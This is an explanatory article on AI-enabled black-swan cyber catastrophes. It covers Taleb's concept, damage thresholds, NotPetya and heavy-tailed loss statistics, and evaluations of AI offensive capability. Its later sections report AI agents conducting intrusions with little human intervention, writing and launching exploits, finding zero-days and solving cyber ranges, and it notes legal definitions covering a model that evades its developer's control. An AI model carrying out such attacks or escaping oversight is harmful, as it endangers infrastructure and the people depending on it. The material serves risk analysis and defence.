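# Black-swan cyber catastrophes enabled by AI, and the guardrails organisations build against them

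## What is a black-swan cyber event, and what makes one AI-enabled?

A black-swan cyber event is an attack on computer systems, or a failure inside them, that people would not ordinarily expect, that does extreme damage, and that makes sense only afterwards. It is AI-enabled if an AI system advised the people behind it, carried out part of the work, or acted on its own.

The usual example is a blackout. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* summarises a scenario developed by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, in which hackers destabilise parts of the US power grid. The attack cuts electricity to 93 million people across fifteen states and Washington, D.C. The blackout disrupts water supplies and transport, causes deaths, and costs the economy as much as a trillion dollars. Other scenarios involve attacks on a payment network,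 a group of hospitals, or a program that thousands of firms run.

### Black swans and grey swans

Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *Prologue to The Black Swan* (2007) defines a Black Swan as an event with three attributes. It is an outlier, meaning that nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. Its impact is extreme. And after it has happened, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. The name comes from people in the Old World, who believed that all swans were white because they had seen no others, until they found black swans in Australia.

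That habit of explaining events afterwards causes particular trouble in computer security. After a large breach, investigators can usually find a warning that somebody ignored or a machine that nobody had updated, but at the time that warning was one of many, most of which came to nothing.

Taleb later added that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. In a footnote to the *Prologue* on his website, Fooled by Randomness, he notes that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but certainly not for the perpetrators. The same holds when an intruder spends months inside a power company's network planning an attack that the company does not foresee.

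Surprise can also help cause a black-swan event. Taleb argues that if anyone had taken the risk seriously on September 10, 2001, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attack would not have happened, though something else might have. Unlike a natural hazard, an attacker who learns that one route is closed can look for another, so knowing about a particular danger becomes less useful once the attacker knows that the defender is aware of it.

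Some extreme events are easier to see coming. Taleb's *Glossary* defines a "Mandelbrotian Gray Swan", named after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, as an event such as an earthquake or a stock-market crash, which people can take into account to some degree but whose properties they cannot work out completely or calculate precisely. Popular usage has shifted the emphasis from the limits of calculation to neglect. An article that Stuff, a technology news site, republished in 2025 describes grey swans as shocks that people know could be massive but don't, or won't, adequately prepare for, and it lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among them. For cyber risk, the sense that matters combines the two, so a grey swan is a rare, extreme event that people can foresee in outline but have prepared for poorly.

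Once Lloyd's has published a scenario with the number of states affected, a blackout of that kind is no longer strictly a black swan, at least for anyone who has read it. Almost everything specialists write about "cyber black swans" has the same problem. For example, the 2023 paper *Managing Cyber Black Swans* is about early-warning indicators for events that, by Taleb's definition, give no convincing warning.

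The paradox does less harm than it seems to, because an event that is foreseeable in outline can still be a black swan in its details. Many people expect that a cyberattack will some day cut off an essential service across a wide area. But nobody can say which product will fail, which two apparently separate systems will turn out to rely on the same supplier, or how long the repair will take, and much of the damage depends on details like these. Taleb uses the Maginot Line to warn against preparing too narrowly. France built that wall along the route of the previous German invasion, and the next invasion went around it. His glossary entry for "Black Swan blindness" adds that people underestimate the role of black swans in general and occasionally overestimate a specific one. A detailed blackout scenario is therefore a good way to find out what would break, even though it is a poor forecast.

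### Is the label an excuse?

Some risk professionals would like to drop the term "black swan". Sarah Armstrong-Smith, then chief security advisor at Microsoft, called the idea of unpredictable black swans a "fallacy" in a 2023 talk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How the Last Big Breach Will Help You Prepare for the Next Cyber Crisis*. Her examples were the September 11 attacks and COVID-19, which both had precedents that should have put the authorities on guard. She also said that it was only a matter of time before an attack on essential services caused multiple deaths, and that she had never seen a company come close to its worst case in a crisis exercise. For example, many companies plan to restore their systems from backups after a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock up data and demand payment), but the attackers often delete the backups.

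The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell had made the same complaint about industry and government in general in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012), arguing that they use these metaphors as excuses to wait for an accident before acting on the risk. She thinks true black swans are extremely rare, and gives the AIDS virus as an example. Her best counterexample is the Fukushima nuclear accident, discussed in a Stanford University account of her work, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management* (2012). The plant's designers ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had produced waves similar to those that struck in March 2011.

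These criticisms apply only partly to Taleb. He has himself declined to call COVID-19 a black swan, because he thought a pandemic was bound to come. On September 11, he can reply that his third attribute predicts that people will find precedents afterwards. A fairer test is whether a warning was on record beforehand and was specific enough to act on. Fukushima and most ransomware attacks are not black swans by that test. GARP's *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from an association of risk professionals, describes the ransomware victims as "inadequately protected but not unawares". The critics are right about how people use the term, but the concept still applies to the smaller set of cases in which nobody had a usable warning.

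Taleb writes that because black swans are unpredictable, people need to adjust to their existence rather than try to forecast them. In *The Six Mistakes Executives Make in Risk Management*, Taleb, Goldstein and Spitznagel list the belief that one can manage risk by predicting extreme events as the first mistake, and recommend reducing vulnerability to those events instead. For example, a hospital that can run on paper records for a week has some protection against ransomware, a faulty software update, a supplier's bankruptcy and anything else that leaves it without computers, and it doesn't have to predict which will happen.

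Paté-Cornell would agree with much of that, but she would still estimate probabilities. Because reliable statistics on the whole system do not exist, she breaks it into its components and their dependencies and estimates the probability of each chain of failures. Taleb distrusts such numbers when the events are extreme. The *Black swan* entry in LessWrong Wiki, from a community site about reasoning, offers a decent argument on her side, which is that anyone who decides how much to spend on protection has already acted as if the event had some probability, whether or not they wrote it down. The hospital does this when it chooses whether to prepare for a week of paper records or a month.

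Taleb also explains why this kind of protection tends to be scarce. He imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked cockpit doors just before September 11, 2001. The attack never happens, nobody learns that it would have, and the public resents the expense. Measures against a cyber catastrophe have the same problem, because when they work, nobody sees what they prevented.

### Some basic terms

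A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an outsider could abuse. An *exploit* is a way to abuse it, and a *patch* is an update that removes it. A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, so a flaw can stay dangerous long after the supplier has released the fix.

*Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and refrigeration, rather than the office computers that handle email and invoices. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rank intrusions on seven levels according to where in an organisation the intruder is found. The lowest level is the outer edge of the business network, the sixth is the controllers that run critical processes, and the seventh is safety systems such as fire suppression. Armstrong-Smith predicts deaths because, she says, attackers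 are increasingly getting into operational networks, where they can do far more destruction than in an office system.

*Critical infrastructure* is the set of services, among them electricity, water, hospitals and payments, whose loss would endanger public safety or the economy.

A *frontier model* is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, places safety and reporting duties on the developers of such models. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

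A *guardrail* is any technical, organisational or legal measure that makes a catastrophic event less likely or limits its damage. Examples include a model's refusal to write an exploit and a valve that a worker can still turn by hand.

### How much of the work does the AI do?

"AI-enabled" covers very different situations. At one end, a person asks a model to find flaws in a program or draft malicious code, then carries out the intrusion themselves. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 distinguishes this assistance from execution, in which the AI performs the operation itself.

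In the middle, people choose the aim and AI carries out steps towards it. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, in an attempt to infiltrate technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which identified the case in September 2025, thought it might be the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run "without substantial human intervention", although people were still behind it.

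In the most autonomous case, an AI agent plans and carries out a cyber operation without continuous human direction. Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems could not reliably complete long, multi-stage attacks without people. Gizmodo's *A Fundamentally New Threat* reports that by June, however, researchers had built a self-spreading program that devised a new attack for each machine it encountered in an isolated test network.

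These are points on a scale, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a wide spectrum between risks that come from humans and risks that come from AIs. For cyberattacks, SB 53 draws the line close to the autonomous end. A disaster involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons can meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk if a model provided expert-level help. A cyberattack can meet it only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. On a plain reading, the definition would exclude a city blackout caused by a gang acting on a chatbot's advice, however many people died.

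### How bad is "catastrophic"?

Sources disagree on how large a cyber event must be to count as a catastrophe. SB 53 sets thresholds in casualties and dollars, while the US government's severity scale describes the harm in words. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, uses a threshold of $100 billion in economic damage but suggests that $10 billion would be more useful. Chin, who focuses on threats to the world as a whole, sets a far higher threshold.

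| Yardstick | What reaches it |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (AGORA) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident |
| Top level of the US scale, "Emergency (Black)" (CISA) | An imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government, or American lives; no figures |
| Lower research mark (GovAI) | $10 billion in damage from an attack on the grid |
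| Higher research mark (GovAI) | $100 billion in economic damage from an attack on the grid |
| Global catastrophe (Chin) | For example, several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order |

None of these figures follows from a theory. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at 100 people, and the final law lowered it to 50.

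The cyberattacks of 2017 show how much the choice of threshold affects whether an event counts as catastrophic. The malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world within six weeks and together did more than $10 billion of economic harm. That is over ten times SB 53's dollar threshold, although no frontier model was involved. It is about equal to GovAI's lower threshold and far below Chin's. The Oxford professor Ciaran Martin looks back on both attacks in *Does digital security equilibrium hold under AI* (2025) and concludes that the damage was "not truly catastrophic".

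The thresholds also measure different things. SB 53 covers property damage, while GovAI uses the broader category of economic damage, which includes business lost during a blackout. Casualty thresholds are hard to apply because, Martin notes, official statistics in most developed countries tend not to attribute any deaths to cyberattacks. A patient who dies because a hospital's systems are down may never be recorded as a cyber casualty. SB 53 also applies to single incidents, but some former US officials told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter that a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous as one big one.

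AI developers and governments use damage thresholds to decide when to add costly safeguards. A grid attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. GovAI concludes that this threshold is a poor trigger for safeguards, because an AI system that could help relatively unskilled attackers do that much damage would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields too. Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage look "qualitatively easier". Two analysts who agree on every technical fact about the grid could therefore disagree about whether AI makes a catastrophic attack feasible, if one sets the threshold at $100 billion and the other at $10 billion.

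## What do past losses say about a far worse attack?

People who ask how much worse a cyberattack could get are usually thinking of NotPetya, the larger of the two attacks of 2017. NotPetya also shows how uncertain even a well-studied loss can be.

### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released a malicious program meant to cripple Ukraine's critical infrastructure. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) report in *Pirates without Borders* that the hackers had tampered with an accounting program that firms across Ukraine used for tax reporting, so the attack infected most companies operating in the country, including the local subsidiaries of multinationals. The malicious program looked like ransomware, but its makers wanted to paralyse the victims' networks rather than collect ransoms, so they had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes.

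NotPetya spread from the Ukrainian subsidiaries through company networks around the world without anyone steering it. Part of its code came from a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked two months earlier. Microsoft had already released a patch, but NotPetya could take passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to infect the patched ones around it. It reached about 200,000 computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018).

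The NotPetya attack shut down the computers, phones and gate system at the Danish shipping company Maersk's terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, and workers switched to paper. Maersk's chairman said the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he would normally expect to take six months (Shepherd, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Meanwhile, staff did so much by hand that volume fell by only about 20 percent, but the company still lost between $250 million and $300 million.

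Other companies lost more. Crosignani and colleagues found costs of $670 million at the drug maker Merck, which could not fulfil orders for some vaccines, and $400 million at FedEx, whose European subsidiary was still using manual processes six weeks later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost the systems it used for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month.

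The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The usual estimate of the total loss, about $10 billion, also comes from the White House, and the insurance researcher Johansmeyer considers it the most credible one in *Rewriting History* (2026). It is roughly consistent with figures from Crosignani and colleagues, which add up to about $9 billion. The eight listed companies in their table reported costs of about $1.8 billion, and those companies' customers, who could not get what they had ordered, lost another $7.3 billion on a conservative estimate. The close match is partly luck, since the eight companies include no Ukrainian firms, hospitals or privately held companies.

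Other estimates are much further apart. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021), which studies how cyber losses spread between interdependent systems, provides both the lowest figure in Johansmeyer's collection, $3 billion, and the highest, $57 billion. Johansmeyer discards both as outliers. Sources also disagree about how much of the damage happened in Ukraine. The security company ESET said 80 percent, but The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the local damage at $560 million, less than 6 percent of a $10 billion total. ESET was probably counting something other than money, such as infected machines.

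### The record since 1998

Most large incidents cost far less than NotPetya. Surnow writes in *Who Pays?* that a cyberattack can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and that losses reach billions when an attack breaches several firms and disrupts others downstream. A few single victims have lost more than $1 billion. A data breach cost the credit firm Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

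Johansmeyer has tried to add up the losses from cyber catastrophes, which he defines as events that hit a significant number of victims at once and cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars. This definition excludes Equifax and Bybit. He found 24 such events between 1998 and 2024, with a combined cost of about $356 billion, adjusted for inflation.

NotPetya, at $13 billion in 2025 dollars, ranks tenth on his list. The two largest events are SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), email worms that cost about $73 billion each and together account for 41 percent of the total. The average event cost $14.8 billion, but half cost $5 billion or less.

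Events before 2005 account for 82 percent of this damage. The seven events since 2009, including the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, cost less than $25 billion altogether. In his slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, Johansmeyer (2026) lists the fall in losses since 2008 as an open question that needs serious research. He also compares the total with the cost of natural disasters in 2024, which was $320 billion according to his article and $636 billion according to his slides. Natural disasters therefore did about as much damage in one year as cyber catastrophes did in 27 years by the lower figure, and a good deal more by the higher one.

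Johansmeyer acknowledges that many of the loss figures come from popular articles listing the worst viruses in history. For the earliest event on the list, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he chose $1 billion before adjusting for inflation. For SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, three of the four largest events, he chose values in line with those of a single firm, Mi2g, which critics had accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Those three events make up more than half of the total. The list has also grown recently. An earlier version, in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, had 21 events totalling $310.4 billion.

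Johansmeyer replies that if the estimates are too high, cyber catastrophes look even smaller next to natural disasters. That is true of the total, but the early figures are the most doubtful, and if those are too high, some of the decline he observes afterwards is not real. Inflated early figures might also explain why the White House called NotPetya the costliest attack in history when his list ranks nine earlier events above it.

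### Heavy tails

Two of the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list account for two fifths of the total losses. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. By contrast, the tallest of a thousand adults is nowhere near twice the average height, and removing that person would hardly change the average. When losses are heavy-tailed, the largest can exceed all the others combined, and the average is a poor guide to the typical loss. For example, *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) lists 719 malicious data breaches with a known cost. The median cost was about $500,000 and the mean was about $25 million.

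The simplest model of a heavy tail is a *power law*. Choose a minimum loss *u*, above which the model applies. The chance that a loss above *u* turns out to be larger than some amount *x* is then

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−α)

where α (alpha) is the *tail index*, which sets how fast large losses become rarer. If α is 0.7, losses above ten times a given size are 10^(−0.7), or about one fifth, as frequent as losses above that size. If α is 2, they are one hundredth as frequent. The gap widens quickly further out. At 0.7, about one loss in 126 is more than a thousand times the minimum, while at 2 it is one in a million.

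The index also determines whether the losses have a finite mean. Sorting the losses into bands shows why. The first band runs from *u* to 10*u*, the second from 10*u* to 100*u*, and so on, so losses in each band are ten times as large as in the band below. At an index of 0.7, each band holds one fifth as many losses as the band below, so it adds twice as much to the mean: 2.3*u*, then 4.6*u*, then 9.2*u*, and so on. The mean is therefore infinite. At an index of 2, each band holds only a hundredth as many losses and adds a tenth as much, so the mean settles at 2*u*. At an index of 1, every band adds the same amount, so the mean is still infinite. Above 1, the mean is αu/(α − 1), where α is the index.

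Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that nobody can lose an infinite amount of money, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the losses better than the alternatives. They add that capping the losses, which makes the mean finite, can produce varying or even misleading results.

A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose that no loss can exceed *c* times the minimum, and count anything larger as exactly that amount. The mean is then

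u × [1 + (c^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)]

With an index of 0.7, the average loss is about 24*u* if the cap is 1,000 times the minimum, and about 50*u* if the cap is 10,000 times the minimum. With an index of 2, it is about 2*u* under either cap. So when the index is low, the average loss depends heavily on the cap, and all past losses may have been far below that cap. An average of past losses is no substitute, because it tends to jump whenever a new record loss occurs.

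### What index do cyber losses have?

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, made one of the first estimates, using 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008 in which organisations, mainly in the United States, lost people's personal data. Among incidents involving more than about 70,000 people, the number of identities stolen per incident followed a power law with an index of 0.7, give or take 0.1. They found no significant difference between companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. With an index this low, twice as many years should bring more than two and a half times as many stolen identities, even if the number of incidents per year stays constant, because a longer period has more chances to include an enormous incident.

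A breach that exposes ten times as many identities, however, does not necessarily cost ten times as much. Later researchers measured financial losses instead. Chen and Wang cite two studies by Martin Eling and co-authors that put the index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear power accidents.

Malavasi and colleagues found even heavier tails in a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Most of their estimates of the index fell below 0.5, and they concluded that cyber losses are generally "of the infinite mean type", whatever the industry or kind of incident. But they could use only 3,792 of the events, because the rest lacked either a cost or basic facts about the company. If journalists and courts are more likely to put a figure on a large loss than on a small one, the usable events over-represent large losses.

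*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) points the other way. The researchers analysed complaints to the French *Gendarmerie*, the police force that covers rural areas and the outskirts of cities. From about 61,000 complaints with a reported loss, they estimated a tail index of 1.24, which means that losses have a finite mean but an infinite variance. They present this as confirmation that insurers can cover the risk.

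That conclusion depends partly on the method. In the same study, an older and more standard method gave an index of about 1.04 for the same complaints, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.8, so by that method the French data do not rule out an infinite mean. The complaints also come largely from individuals and small businesses, and the tail in this study begins at about €10,000. Both camps may well be right about their own data, with fraud losses among individuals and small businesses having a lighter tail than multinationals' losses to data breaches.

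### From past losses to a far worse one

Johansmeyer's list has 24 events above $800 million in 27 years. An index from one of these studies can be used to estimate the chance of a disaster only if event sizes follow a power law from $800 million up. In that case, the average wait for an event above $800 billion, a thousand times the minimum, would be as follows.

| Tail index | Losses ten times larger are | Average wait for an event above $800 billion |
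|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (most of Malavasi and colleagues' estimates are below this) | one third as frequent | 36 years |
| 0.7 (Maillart and Sornette) | one fifth as frequent | 140 years |
| 1.24 (Dacorogna and colleagues) | one seventeenth as frequent | 6,000 years |
| 2 (for comparison) | one hundredth as frequent | 1.1 million years |

These waits are too uncertain to use as forecasts. The choice among published indices alone can change the estimate from a few decades to several thousand years, and a planner would prepare very differently for each.

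The list narrows the range a little. If the index were 2, only one event in a hundred should exceed $8 billion, but ten of the 24 did. If it were 1.24, only one or two of the 24 should. The full list is therefore evidence for a low index, provided the early estimates are roughly right. If we rely only on the seven events since 2009, either 0.7 or 1.24 fits, because only one of them (NotPetya) exceeded $8 billion.

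A more basic problem is that the published indices describe losses to single companies. In Malavasi and colleagues' analysis, an attack like NotPetya appears as a Merck loss, a FedEx loss and so on. The catastrophe that people worry about is the sum of thousands of such losses from one cause, plus the losses of everyone who depended on the victims. In Crosignani and colleagues' study, customers of the companies that NotPetya hit directly lost four times as much as the companies themselves. The total depends on how many organisations share a weakness, and a list of separate company losses contains almost no information about that.

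A power law cannot continue forever, either. Maillart and Sornette found upper limits in their data, since an organisation cannot lose more records than it holds, and the largest breaches grew with the size of the organisation. For a disruptive attack, the limit depends on how much activity stops and for how long. Maersk kept most of its cargo moving and rebuilt in ten days, but it would have lost far more if rebuilding had taken six months, which its chairman thought was normal.

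Nobody knows the ceiling on losses for a whole economy. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that loss estimates for extreme scenarios can vary tenfold depending on what the modeller assumes about recovery and disruption. In the calculation above, with an index of 0.7, raising the ceiling tenfold roughly doubles the average loss.

Johansmeyer is sceptical of the largest scenarios. In one that Lloyd's published in 2023, an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years, nearly 50 times the cost of SoBig. He finds it hard to give much credence to a prediction extrapolated so far from so little data. This is a fair objection to the number, but it doesn't show that such an attack is impossible. In 1999, the largest event on his list had cost $2.9 billion, and someone could have used the same reasoning to dismiss the possibility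 of SoBig, which came four years later and cost 25 times as much.

### If AI changes the process

All of this assumes that future losses come from the same process as past ones. Maillart and Sornette's data end in 2008 and Malavasi and colleagues' in 2020, before attackers had capable AI models. Conditions have changed a great deal since. For example, Surnow reports that the time between a vulnerability's public disclosure and its use as a weapon fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026.

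AI might change the number of incidents, the mix of small and large ones, or both. Maillart and Sornette looked at these separately for data thefts and found that between 2000 and mid-2006 the number grew explosively but the mix stayed the same. If AI has the same effect and makes incidents of every size ten times as frequent, the 140-year wait in the table becomes 14 years, even though the index stays the same.

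AI could also change the mix of small and large incidents. Attackers who can handle many more victims at once would make the tail heavier, and defenders who can repair systems faster would make it lighter. If the mix changed, even a perfect estimate of the old tail index would no longer apply. The mix held steady from 2000 to 2008, which is some reason to expect it to stay the same, but that is one case, from a period when people did all the hacking, and it concerns stolen records rather than disrupted services.

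### What the low base rate is worth

No event on Johansmeyer's list reached $100 billion, the higher of GovAI's two thresholds. If such events struck at random, once every nine years on average, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 27 years, so the record is good evidence that they are rarer than that. If they struck once every 50 years on average, the chance would be 58 percent. The record is therefore consistent with catastrophes of this size being very unlikely in any given year, but also with one being more likely than not within a working lifetime.

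Johansmeyer writes in his slides that cataclysmic events "have not featured and are unlikely to". That is a reasonable judgement for next year on the historical record alone, but it needs further argument for the next few decades, for example that defences have improved permanently or that possible losses have a low upper limit. He suggests that the maturing of the internet has itself improved security, which would explain the falling losses, but he says nobody has yet done the work to find out. The heavy-tail studies give good reason not to treat the largest past loss as the largest possible one, but they do not show that a much larger one is coming.

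Past losses reflect what attackers chose to do as well as what they were able to do. NotPetya hurt Russia's own companies, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative argues that the risk of such spillover makes states somewhat more cautious about offensive cyber operations. If this caution has kept past losses down, the low base rate is a poor guide to attacks by a government at war that has stopped worrying about spillover, or by a criminal group that never worried about it.

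## What does AI change about cyberattack and defence?

AI could raise the risk of a catastrophe by making attacks of every size more frequent, or by letting one attacker do more damage. Researchers have measured fairly well how much it costs to have a model do a skilled hacker's work on a test system, and how quickly models are improving at finding flaws and completing long operations. They know much less about how many victims one attacker can now handle, or how well models perform against defenders who actively respond.

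### The cost of skill

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has given people and AI the same hacking tests. In its first study, people had eight hours to attempt "capture-the-flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They had access to chatbots based on the best models of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and even participants with some background in security almost never solved the harder challenges.

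In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that can write and run programs. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

In the 2025 study a person did the work and asked the AI for advice, while in the 2026 study the AI did the work, so some of the improvement may come from removing the person. The reason for the improvement makes little difference to an attacker. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

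Google's threat analysts call the price of the best models and of computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers get around this by breaking into companies' cloud accounts and running models at the victims' expense. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes cases in which the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million.

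### Speed

When a supplier releases a patch, attackers learn that every machine without it has a flaw. In Surnow's figures, the time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from years to days between 2018 and 2026. AI models could not write working exploits for most of that period, so AI probably explains only the latest part of the fall.

Recent cases link the speed to AI more directly. In late August 2026, attackers began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Researchers using AI had working attacks within a day, according to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, a Spanish news report on Google's findings. Four days later, an attacker who had probably also used AI hit hundreds of organisations. Help Net Security reports that a suspected criminal used an AI coding tool to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials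 in less than six hours. The AI dealt with problems as they came up, and the thief got thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

### Many targets at once

In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing networks that attackers had been using since at least August. The bureau said the tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

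Attackers could reach many victims long before AI. NotPetya spread around the world without human direction, but it used the same few methods everywhere, and a network that blocked those methods was safe. Tailoring an attack to each victim has required people to work on each one. An AI agent that adjusts to what it finds could remove that limit, so attacks that used to hit one company at a time could hit hundreds.

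That would make the tail of losses heavier, but the evidence for it comes from individual cases rather than measurements. The attacker in the PaperCut case hit hundreds of organisations through one product, as criminals have also done without AI. None of the cases includes an estimate of how many victims the same people could have handled without AI.

### Finding vulnerabilities

Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, uses its FrontierCyber test to assess whether models can break into real products. Unlike capture-the-flag challenges, which contain planted flaws, FrontierCyber uses current commercial software and hardware as they are, so the model may have to discover a vulnerability that nobody knows about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

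| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so people are not very good at predicting what will be difficult for a model. It also found several *zero-days*, vulnerabilities with no patch yet. One was in a widely used database program and would let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a protective layer that a real attacker would also have to get through.

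OpenAI got a similar result in its own test of 20 severe vulnerabilities. Astra found and exploited two flaws that were not part of the test, according to Fortune (2026).

Attackers also seem to be finding more zero-days. Google counted 22 exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. However, one month is a small sample, and the monthly average for 2026 was only 11, so August may be an exception.

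### Long operations

A real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models available by the end of January 2026 and found that they solved easier challenges quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. When a first attempt went wrong, the models typically failed to correct it.

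In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a *cyber range*, or simulated network for practising attacks. The range requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 across all attempts. The next best model averaged 16.

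AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. A US security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI did not plant an attack route through the network. The models started without login credentials and had a single goal, to gain administrative control of the research section.

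In results AISI published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve its hardened cyber range, and the older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

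| AISI range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate network) | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, first version | none |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened corporate network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
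| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AI agents also get further through cyberattacks when they use more computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same additional progress. The researchers saw no point at which the gains stopped, so a test with a fixed computing budget tends to underestimate what an attacker with a larger one could do.

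### How fast is this improving?

AISI tracks progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that AISI expected it to complete 80 percent of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks it was tested on.

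In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. In a year, the time horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second. The research firm Lyptus, working with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

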